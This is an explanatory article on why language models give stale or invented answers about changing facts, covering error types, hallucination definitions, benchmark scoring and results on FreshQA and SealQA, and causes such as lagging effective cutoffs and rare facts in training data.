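# Model errors on changing facts, and how temporal tags on test questions affect accuracy results

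## What makes a fact unstable in time, and what kinds of error follow?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from text that their developers gathered up to some date. After that date, offices pass to new people, companies change hands, statistical agencies publish new figures, and investigations settle open questions. A test of factual accuracy therefore measures both how much a model learned and how much the facts have changed since. To separate the two, some evaluators give each test question a temporal tag, which records how the question relates to time (for example, whether its answer is stable, has changed, or belongs to a current debate). The model never sees the tag, which affects only how people sort and interpret the scores. Interpreting them requires terms for different kinds of error, because answers about changing facts go wrong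 in several largely unrelated ways.

### How a model comes to hold facts

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements in this text are not labeled as true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent language, whose overall distribution it approximates, and it learns facts as a by-product. If thousands of pages follow the words "the British prime minister" with "Keir Starmer", that continuation becomes probable, and the model tends to produce it when a user asks who the prime minister is.

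Pretraining works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, and badly for facts without one. A person's birthday can't be inferred from the rest of the text, so a model whose training text states it once or never can only guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

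The knowledge stored in a model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) stays fixed after training while the world changes, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists as a cause of error. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date from which the training text comes, according to the developer. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model knows a given subject, and it is often earlier. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), Herel, Mikolov and colleagues put dates in front of the sentences "Donald Trump is the US president" and "Joe Biden is the US president" and measured the probability that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to each. The relative probabilities followed the two men's terms of office. The model's training data stop at the end of 2023, and the researchers treat its preferences for later dates as extrapolation.

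Many chatbots now use web search in addition to what the model learned in training. In a closed-book test, the model answers from training alone, without search or supplied documents.

### A fact as a function of time

"Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" has no answer until someone supplies a date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, make this exact. They write a fact as a pair of an entity *e* and a relation *r*, here the United Kingdom and its head of government. Each pair has a series of holders, and each holder *h* is correct over one interval, which includes its start date and excludes its end date. A question is the pair plus a date *t*, and the correct answer is

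answer(*e*, *r*, *t*) = *h*ᵢ, where startᵢ ≤ *t* < endᵢ.

Keir Starmer was prime minister from July 2024 until Monday 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham's term began. That day Starmer gave his resignation to the king, who then invited Burnham to form a government. The correct name also depends on which relation a question asks about, because the party leadership changed hands earlier. According to WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026), Starmer resigned as Labour leader on 22 June, and Burnham took over the party on Friday 17 July. On Saturday 18 July, "Who leads the Labour Party?" and "Who is prime minister?" therefore had different answers, although Starmer had been the answer to both for most of the previous two years.

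A closed-book model with a September 2025 cutoff, asked on 19 July 2026 and again on 21 July who the prime minister is, answers "Keir Starmer" both times. The first answer is right and the second is wrong, though the model has not changed. Elbadry and colleagues call this drift, meaning that the correct value at the model's cutoff differs from the correct value now. Some relations drift quickly; Burnham, for example, is the seventh prime minister since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026).

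A temporally unstable fact is one whose correct statement has changed recently, is likely to change soon, or is not yet established. A stable fact, which some papers call "evergreen", is one whose correct statement nobody expects to change. Adding a date can turn an unstable question into a stable one. For example, the answer to "Who was the UK prime minister on 1 July 2026?" will always be Starmer. But the date doesn't give the model the answer. A model with a 2025 cutoff has no information about 1 July 2026, so it can name Starmer correctly only because the prime minister had not changed since its cutoff.

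A question about a changing fact needs a date precise enough to leave only one correct answer. "Who was prime minister in 2026?" has two, because the office changed hands during the year, and Elbadry and colleagues drop such cases. A reference answer, which is the answer scored as correct on a test, needs a date for the same reason. This as-of date is the date for which the evaluator declares the answer correct, so a complete entry would be "Andy Burnham, as of 2 December 2026" rather than the name alone.

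Statistics change as office holders do, but more often, and people as well as models give figures that are out of date. On 2 December 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that 400 hotels were housing asylum seekers when his party took office. That was roughly the number in 2023. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported in *Andy Burnham repeats two incorrect claims during PMQs* (2026) that the number had passed 400 in the summer of 2023, but was 213 when Labour came in in July 2024 and around 140 by November 2026.

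### Replaced, not yet established, disputed

People describe all sorts of questions as "in flux", and the phrase hides three conditions that call for different answers.

A new prime minister has replaced the old one, so the correct answer has changed. There is still a correct answer at every moment, and anyone with a recent enough source can look it up.

Breaking news differs because the fact stays the same while what people can establish about it changes. In March 2026, an arson attack hit ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in Golders Green, London, and an image of burning ambulances spread online. The image was AI-generated and did not show the attack, but until somebody had checked, the right reply was that it was unconfirmed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by letting a claim be true, false or unknown. A claim about an event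 whose facts are not yet established starts as unknown and may later change once, to true or false.

A question is disputed when informed sources disagree on it, even if the facts behind it are not changing. For example, whether the restrictions in a proposed British law on assisted dying are "strict" is a matter of judgement, and people would still disagree about it if the text stayed the same for a year. Waiting for a newer source does not settle such a question, so a good answer reports who holds which view. A question can also be both disputed and changing, as when Parliament amends a bill that people are still arguing about.

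### The errors that follow

A model that names Starmer as prime minister in September 2026 gives a stale answer, one that was once correct but no longer is. DeepSeek gave this answer on 15 September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish press report on a Full Fact test. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that, when the BBC tested AI assistants on news questions, ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak as still prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as still first minister of Scotland after they had left office.

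A confabulation was never correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

To tell a stale answer from a confabulation, a grader needs the whole list of past holders. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff is September 2022, about football coaches in 2026. For Paris Saint-Germain the model named Tuchel, a former coach of the club. For NK Lokomotiva it named Bilić, who is not in their timeline of that club's coaches. A grader who has only the current answers, Luis Enrique and Jelavić, would mark both replies wrong without being able to tell the two errors apart, even though they are distinguishable in the model's internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues took their timelines from Wikidata, a public database, and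 if it omitted a caretaker coach, a stale answer naming that coach would look like a confabulation.

They also distinguish a case that the cutoff can't explain, because the fact changed before it. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the same model answered Toshiba, although Sharp owned it by then.

Other errors begin in the question. A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, and a good answer points it out. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for invented content, gives the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, and a model that describes the shop's unique collections. A premise can also become false over time. "What has Prime Minister Starmer announced this week?" was a fair question in early July 2026 but had a false premise by August. A closed-book model with an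 older cutoff has no training text showing that the premise is now false.

Finally, a model can state an unsettled matter as settled. In the BBC's research, ChatGPT and Copilot described the proposed restrictions on assisted dying as strict. Research Live lists this among cases where assistants presented the opinions of people quoted in the news as fact. When Full Fact put claims about current events to several chatbots shortly before publishing its own checks, Grok asserted that the image of the ambulances showed the real attack. The claim was false, but even if the image had been genuine, asserting this without qualification would have been premature on the evidence then available.

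### Whether a stale answer is a hallucination

People tend to call all of these errors "hallucination", but the field has not settled on a single working definition, as *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges before offering its own. Liu and colleagues trace how the word's meaning changed. Researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization research, it came to mean anything the source document did not support, even if true. Many current papers use it for fluent text that is factually wrong.

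A stale answer counts as a hallucination under a broad definition of the term. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and "Keir Starmer is prime minister" was plausible and false in August 2026. *Large Language Models Hallucination* counts outdated knowledge as a source of hallucination and explicitly includes responses that were once accurate. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also lists outdated training data as a cause.

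Bang and colleagues disagree, defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data or the text it was given. Their example is a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that, when asked about the latest Summer Olympics, answers with the Tokyo games of 2021. After Paris 2024 that answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they class it as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. They make this distinction largely because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying current documents does. They also exempt controversial statements that have some support in the training data, so a one-sided answer on assisted dying could also fall outside their definition.

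The two definitions coincide as long as facts do not change. Kalai and colleagues, who use the broad definition, note that their lower bound also covers errors "not grounded in the training data", because they assume that the training data are valid and a false statement cannot be grounded in true ones. When facts change, however, a false statement can be grounded in data that were true when written. "Keir Starmer is prime minister" was true when journalists wrote it in 2025, but a model that repeats it in August 2026 makes an error that is grounded in its training data.

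Hedging can also affect whether an answer counts as a hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* reserves the term for statements made without qualifying language, so "Keir Starmer, as of my last update" would seem not to count. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticizes most evaluations because they cannot distinguish a confident wrong answer from a suitably uncertain one.

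Liu and colleagues propose what looks like the best solution. They say anyone who alleges a hallucination should first name the reference world, the body of facts against which they judge the claim. For open questions, this should be a versioned source, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. The answer "Starmer" is true against a snapshot from June 2026 but false against one from August. The evaluator still has to choose the snapshot, and naming it doesn't help a user who wanted to know who runs the country. Two published hallucination rates may not be comparable, because they may have been judged against different reference worlds.

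### Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate

For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate are the percentages of all questions asked that get each kind of reply, so they add up to 100%.

Suppose two models take a closed-book test of ten questions. Six concern stable facts, and both models get all six right. The other four are about who currently holds posts that got new holders after both models' cutoffs. Model A declines to answer three of these and gives a stale answer to the fourth, while Model B gives stale answers to all four.

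| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Models A and B tie on a leaderboard that reports accuracy, even though Model B gives users four times as many false statements. Some reports divide correct answers by attempted questions instead of all questions, which would give Model A 86% (six out of seven) and leave Model B at 60%, so it is worth checking which denominator a report uses.

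Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI reports 22% accuracy for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for the older o4-mini. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older one abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. Naming the last known prime minister is much more likely to be right, and the answer stays correct until the day of the handover.

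All three rates require that single right answer. For a value that changes, an as-of date determines it. While the facts of an event are not yet established, "nobody has confirmed this" is the correct reply, but a careless grader will count it as an abstention. A disputed question has no single right answer, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a correct reply before measuring accuracy.

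## How much worse do models do on facts that change?

To compare accuracy on stable and changing facts, evaluators need questions sorted by how often the answers change. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues introduced FreshQA, a set of such questions, in *FreshLLMs* (2023). The models they tested are long out of date, but later researchers have kept their categories, so the 2023 results are a useful baseline.

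### FreshQA's categories and its two grades

Researchers and paid freelancers wrote FreshQA's 600 questions. The test uses 500 of them, 125 in each of four categories. Never-changing questions, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, have answers that almost never change. The answers to slow-changing questions, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers, typically change over several years. Those to fast-changing questions, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize, typically change within a year or less. The fourth category is false-premise questions, such as one that asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, which he did not play in.

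Vu and colleagues left questions out of FreshQA if their answers were likely to change more than once a week. They also left out controversial questions, so we can learn little about those from the dataset.

The researchers graded the replies in two ways. Under relaxed grading, a reply was correct if its main answer was correct, even if other details were outdated or invented. Under strict grading, any false or outdated detail made the reply wrong. Both modes required a confident, definite answer, so an abstention counted as wrong. The researchers made more than 50,000 of these judgments by hand. When two of them graded the same 100 replies, they agreed on 99% under relaxed grading and 96% under strict grading.

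Strict grading also rejects an answer that carries a knowledge-cutoff disclaimer if the fact could have changed since the cutoff. One model, asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, replied that there were 193 as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The number was right, but the reply got credit only under relaxed grading because a reader could not tell whether it was still current. A reply naming Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals had the same disclaimer but got credit in both modes, because that fact cannot change.

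The scores below come from 26 April 2023, and none of these models had access to search. Each cell shows percent accuracy under relaxed grading, then under strict grading.

| Model | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.0 / 64.3 | 35.2 / 4.0 | 14.4 / 12.0 | 66.9 / 33.9 |
| ChatGPT | 66.7 / 61.9 | 32.8 / 16.0 | 10.4 / 7.2 | 55.6 / 42.7 |
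| GPT-3.5 | 61.1 / 58.7 | 28.0 / 15.2 | 8.0 / 4.0 | 32.3 / 25.8 |
| Codex | 60.3 / 60.3 | 29.6 / 28.0 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 5.6 / 5.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 55.6 / 55.6 | 24.8 / 24.8 | 10.4 / 10.4 | 3.2 / 2.4 |

Under relaxed grading, each of these models scores 45 to 56 percentage points lower on fast-changing questions than on never-changing ones. Some of the few fast-changing questions they get right may be ones where an old answer is correct again. For example, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series when Vu and colleagues wrote, and it had also won in 2020.

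Strict grading seems to reverse the order for GPT-4. Its score on slow-changing questions falls from 35% to 4%, which is below its score on fast-changing questions and far below the score of Flan-PaLM, a Google model that had the right answer less often. Vu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's overall drop mainly to refusals and outdated answers, many of which begin by mentioning its knowledge cutoff. The disclaimer rule probably matters most for slow-changing questions, because GPT-4 often has the right answer but a grader can't assume it still holds. If so, the 4% depends heavily on how GPT-4 phrases its replies.

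Here too, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar accuracy but very different error rates. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, while ChatGPT refused 16%. Assuming no refusals were counted as correct, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to about 26% of all the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT to about 74%.

### Questions with more than one tag

In the released FreshQA data, speed of change and false premise are separate fields, so a question can be tagged for both, although the table's four columns suggest that each question belongs in only one. "In what year did bodybuilding become an Olympic sport?" is tagged as both slow-changing and having a false premise, since bodybuilding is not an Olympic sport. A question about the Zodiac killer's name has the same two tags, but it is really about a fact not yet established, since nobody has identified the killer. FreshQA has no separate tag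 for such questions.

Vu and colleagues scored false-premise questions separately, so their slow-changing column contains only questions with valid premises. Sorting the released file by speed of change alone gives a different group, because at least 50 of the slow-changing questions in the file have a false premise. If we added 50 such questions to the slow-changing group, and GPT-4 did as well on them as on false premises in general, its relaxed score for slow-changing facts would rise from 35% to about 44% with no change in the model.

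Like answers, tags can become out of date. The question "Who is the X Corp.'s CEO?" has had a false premise since Linda Yaccarino left the post in 2025 without a successor, but the premise will be true again if the company appoints one. Other researchers have proposed finer schemes. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), for example, classifies questions by how often their answers are likely to change.

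### Newer models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, sorted much harder questions by FreshQA's three speeds. They wrote questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and revised each one until several models failed it repeatedly. Their results by category cover 254 questions, of which 79 are never-changing, 111 slow-changing and 64 fast-changing. An automatic grader checked whether the main answer was correct, and agreed with human graders on 98% of 100 sampled answers. These are some of the closed-book scores, in percent.

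| Model | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (high reasoning effort) | 27.8 | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 12.6 | 4.7 |

All five models do worst on fast-changing facts. GPT-5's 31-point gap between never-changing and fast-changing questions is too large to be chance, even with groups this small. Its six-point gap between never-changing and slow-changing questions could easily be chance.

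Whether GPT-5 handles change better than GPT-4.1 depends on how we measure the drop in accuracy from never-changing to fast-changing questions. GPT-5 drops more percentage points (31 against 20), but it keeps over a third of its accuracy, while GPT-4.1 keeps about a fourteenth because it got only one fast-changing question right. A model that scores low on never-changing questions can't drop many points, so a small drop can simply reflect poor scores on both kinds of question.

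Comparing GPT-5's 31-point gap with GPT-4's 55-point gap on FreshQA also doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. Pham and colleagues wanted questions that models fail, so a stable fact that every model knows could enter their set only if the question about it was made harder. Their never-changing questions are therefore unusually difficult, and this alone could shrink the gap. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 need particular care, because the researchers used these two models to select the hardest questions. They added GPT-5 after publishing the set and warn that it may have had access to the questions.

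Two papers from autumn 2026 give closed-book scores for newer models on FreshQA. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses only fast-changing questions. GPT-5.4 answered 69% of its FreshQA questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57% and Claude Opus 4.6 43%. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 14% of fast-changing questions correctly. Much of that improvement may be real, but the reference answers have changed since then, and Hu and colleagues used a smaller selection of questions. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. The paper includes no stable questions for comparison.

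*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a version of FreshQA from 21 April 2026 with 147 never-changing, 127 slow-changing and 144 fast-changing questions. Without tools, 14 mostly smaller models averaged 55% on the whole set. On a subset of 90 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 73%, Grok 4.6 70% and Claude Sonnet 5 59%. These figures combine all three categories.

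GPT-5.4 scored 69% on fast-changing questions in one paper and 73% on a mixture of questions in the other. I don't think these scores show that it has nearly closed the gap on facts that change.

The two teams chose different questions and used different graders, and the 73% figure has a 95% interval of 64% to 81%. Few published closed-book scores separate stable from changing facts for models newer than GPT-5, so the size of the gap in today's strongest models is uncertain.

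Some indirect evidence suggests that a gap persists. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), models graded answers against a reference answer that the researchers had swapped for a wrong one. The models were more likely to depart from the supplied reference on never-changing FreshQA questions than on fast-changing ones. The paper cautiously suggests that models may hold weaker beliefs about facts that change quickly. However, this result concerns how firmly models hold their beliefs and does not measure how often those beliefs are right.

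### What else differs between stable and changing questions

If a model scores 69% on one group of questions and 14% on another, changes in the facts don't necessarily explain the gap, because the questions may also differ in other ways.

How often an answer changes doesn't determine whether it changed after a model's cutoff. FreshQA's never-changing questions include one about whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. It did so in 2023, and the answer will stay "yes", but a model with a 2021 cutoff could not have been trained on text reporting it. A slow-changing sports record, on the other hand, may have stood for decades. Vu and colleagues therefore also divided the questions with valid premises by date. Under relaxed grading, GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of those about knowledge from before 2022 and 15% of those about knowledge from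 2022 onwards. That 66-point gap is wider than the 55-point gap between never-changing and fast-changing questions.

GPT-5, whose training cutoff is the end of September 2024, shows a similar pattern on SealQA. It scored 50% on questions whose answers last changed before 2024, 31% on those from 2024 and 16% on those from 2025. We would expect this if the main problem were missing training text. But each group contains different questions, and the recent ones may be harder for other reasons.

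The number of reasoning steps is one possible explanation for the gap between fast-changing and never-changing questions. Vu and colleagues distinguish one-hop questions, which state everything needed to look up the answer, from multi-hop questions, which require an intermediate step (to give the height of the world's tallest building, a model must first work out which building that is). Under relaxed grading, GPT-4 scored 39% on one-hop and 41% on multi-hop questions, while Codex, another OpenAI model, scored 35% and 24%. Even if all the fast-changing questions were multi-hop and all the never-changing ones were one-hop, Codex's 11-point difference would leave most of its 54-point gap between those categories unexplained, unless extra steps lower accuracy far more within a category than they do overall.

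False premises explain little of these gaps either. Vu and colleagues scored them separately, and only about 4% of SealQA's questions contain one.

Questions about changing facts may also be harder for reasons other than the change itself. One fast-changing SealQA question asks how many offices Google has opened across three regions since January 2022. Answering it requires comparing two versions of a list and subtracting one total from the other. A never-changing question in the same set asks for the valency of mercury in mercury(I) chloride, which is tricky but standard chemistry. Many changing facts are also running totals, which a model has to get exactly right. FreshQA's graders gave no credit for saying that the novelist Colleen Hoover had published "over 20" books when the reference answer was 25.

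In Hu and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 scored 69% on questions tagged fast-changing from FreshQA but only 30% on questions with the same tag from SealQA. That difference of about 40 points is larger than the 31-point difference between GPT-5's scores on never-changing and fast-changing questions in SealQA. An evaluator who took stable questions from an easy source and changing ones from a hard source could therefore find a large gap even if change had no effect on accuracy.

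Obscurity is the confound that these benchmarks control for least well. Models make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training text, as Kalai and colleagues argued about birthdays. "Who founded Amazon?" has an answer that never changes and appears on countless pages, but far fewer pages mention the latest winner of a board-game prize. Neither FreshQA nor SealQA matches stable and changing questions by how widely known their subjects are. Matching them would be difficult, since a new fact is rare in the training text partly because it is new. If a minister took office a month before a model's cutoff, few pages name her because the change was recent, so her obscurity shouldn't count as a separate cause of errors.

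Some of the 2023 results suggest that questions about changing facts differ from other hard questions. Vu and colleagues tested Google's PaLM in three sizes, with a few worked examples in the prompt. As the model grew from 8 billion to 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, its strict accuracy rose from 4% to 14% to 28% on multi-hop questions, from 23% to 32% to 54% on never-changing questions, and from 1% to 3% to 6% on fast-changing questions. A larger model can learn more from the same text and reason better about it, but it can't learn what the text doesn't contain. If fast-changing questions were hard only because they needed more steps, we would expect size to help more than it did.

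Other results suggest that changing facts are harder for models even with current sources. When Vu and colleagues put current search results into GPT-4's prompt, the gap under relaxed grading narrowed from 55 points to 34. Missing training text can't fully explain the remaining gap, although current answers may also be harder to find and pick out among older pages.

A fairer test would keep the question the same. Evaluators could ask two otherwise similar models who the British prime minister is, one with a cutoff shortly before Andy Burnham took office and one with a cutoff some months after. The office is equally famous in both cases and the question takes the same number of steps, so a difference in accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the change. They could repeat this for many offices, records and prices, including obscure ones. We can't tell from the raw gap between FreshQA's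 categories how much of the difference would remain in such a test.

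## Why do models err most on facts still in flux?

Models do worse on changing facts than on stable ones in FreshQA partly because some facts changed after the models' cutoffs. But models also give answers that were already out of date when their training text ended. Elbadry and colleagues recorded 850 stale answers from six models about posts and companies that got new holders after the models' cutoffs. In 454 of those answers, the model named a holder whose tenure had ended before the cutoff.

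Researchers have proposed several possible causes of such errors. Old statements outnumber new ones in the training text, and some new facts hardly appear there. The model may have learned several conflicting answers to the same question. It also has no information about how much time has passed since its training.

### Old statements outnumber new ones

When someone new takes office, pages about the previous holder stay online. Suppose a training corpus has 900 documents naming a city's former mayor as mayor and 60 naming her successor, who took office two months before the stated cutoff. The training text extends past the handover, as the stated cutoff implies, but a model that reproduced the proportions in the text would name the former mayor 94% of the time (900 out of 960), and a model that always gave its most probable answer would name her every time. If documents about the successor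 kept arriving at 30 a month and no new ones appeared about his predecessor, he would have to be in office for 30 months before as many documents named him as mayor as named her.

Real models don't just count documents, and a question that mentions a recent event could make a model more likely to name the successor. The invented numbers illustrate why a model's knowledge may lag behind its stated cutoff, but they don't measure how long the lag is.

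In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the effective cutoffs of models whose training data are public or at least described. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed each model's perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is low for familiar wording. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

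| Model | Newest relevant text in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Wikipedia, March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | Wikipedia, August 2022 | between 2017 and 2020 |
| FalconRW | web pages, February 2023 | around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia, March 2023 | mid-2019 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is almost four years earlier than the newest copy of Wikipedia in its training data. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in those data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals. A copy made in 2023 contains many old pages, including versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016.

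Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss pages that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles still got in through other websites.

Comparing two versions of Pythia comes close to an experiment on the effect of repetition. The standard version's training data contain the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and its perplexity drops sharply at that month. A second version, trained after the developers removed the duplicates, has no such sharp drop and has an earlier effective cutoff. Repeating the newest source therefore seems to make a model more current. In the mayor example, however, repeating the 60 new documents three times would raise the successor's share only from 6% to 17%.

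Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, larger models had the same effective cutoff as smaller ones, up to 65 billion parameters for LLaMA.

Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the test with *New York Times* articles published between 2016 and mid-2020, using models whose web data ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about where the data stopped, so there was no long lag. A newspaper article usually has one version and one date, whereas a Wikipedia page exists in many versions. A model could therefore predict news reports of a handover well, even if the version of the Wikipedia page it predicts best was written before the handover.

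The main weakness of this method is that perplexity measures familiarity with wording. Editors can rewrite the opening of an article without changing any facts, so a model that best predicts the 2019 wording may still give the 2022 answer. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which many commercial services don't provide.

Later work broadly supports this account. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for estimating when a model's training data end, reports that one model can have several partial cutoffs. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) examines the content of answers instead of the wording of pages. It reports that all eight models tested on medical knowledge had memorized outdated information, and it traces some of that information to the training data.

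### New facts can be rare in the training text

The mayor example assumes that the training text mentions the successor 60 times, but many new facts appear there once or never. Kalai and colleagues explain why models should make errors on such rare facts even if everything in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares generating statements with judging them. The judging test mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as judged "valid" when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that can't tell a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates will do badly, and it will also tend to generate wrong birthdays. The proof shows that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of misjudged statements, minus two correction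 terms that are often small.

They then apply this to arbitrary facts, where no pattern links a question to its answer. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. *m* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 18%.

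The share of facts that appear only once in a sample of text helps to estimate how many facts are missing from it, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose that a sample contains 1,000 mentions of newly appointed officials, and 200 of these concern someone whom the sample mentions only once. About 20% of further mentions should then concern officials who don't appear in the sample, and a model trained on it can only guess about them.

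*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier form of the argument as a reason why models should invent some types of fact more often than others. According to the summary in *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate under certain assumptions roughly equals the missing mass, which is the total probability of facts absent from the training data. The paper also notes that one version of the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate once the corpus is large enough. To avoid this, the original proof needs an extra assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are.

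Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single fixed answer, so extending their argument to changing facts is an inference. "Who is the mayor?" breaks that assumption because the training text contains two answers that were both true when people wrote them. Adding a date to the question gives it a single fixed answer. People keep writing about a period for years afterwards, so questions about the last few months before a training cutoff should have the least supporting text.

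Rarity does little to explain errors on famous facts. Thousands of pages named Andy Burnham as prime minister soon after he took office, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often. The theorem also requires successors to be random, but a deputy is a better guess than a stranger. Finally, the bound is uninformative when there are few plausible answers. If only two candidates stood in an election, there is one wrong answer, so *m* is 1 and the formula subtracts 200%.

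Even where the bound holds, it applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They also argue that later training doesn't push models far enough toward saying "I don't know" because the usual scoring rule rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer, and FreshQA doesn't either.

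As a remedy, they propose telling the model a confidence target *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the mayor named in the training text is still in office. With a target of 50%, the penalty is one point, and naming her has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a target of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), and the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it should name her even if the chance is 5%.

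The survey of benchmarks documents an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's behavior the incentive explains. A model also probably couldn't follow the proposed rule for changing facts without a good estimate of that 70%, which depends on how long ago its training ended.

### Several answers may compete

A model whose training text names two different mayors of the same city may have learned both names. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) call this an intra-memory conflict, a contradiction within what a model has learned. They expected a model with such a conflict to vary its answers more when asked the same question repeatedly, and to be harder to move to a new answer.

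Their dataset has 2,500 static questions, 2,495 temporal ones whose answers are supposed to change over time, and 694 disputable ones whose answers depend on viewpoint. For temporal facts, the researchers chose those with more than one edit in Wikidata. For disputable facts, they looked for words that Wikipedia editors had repeatedly changed back and forth in articles on controversial subjects. Human annotators then checked the disputable questions but agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

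The main test gives a model a Wikipedia passage in which the researchers have replaced the answer with a similar one. Marjanović and colleagues found that models adopted the replacement less often for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. They concluded that supplying documents would work worst for the facts that most need updating. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) repeats this finding and calls it counter-intuitive.

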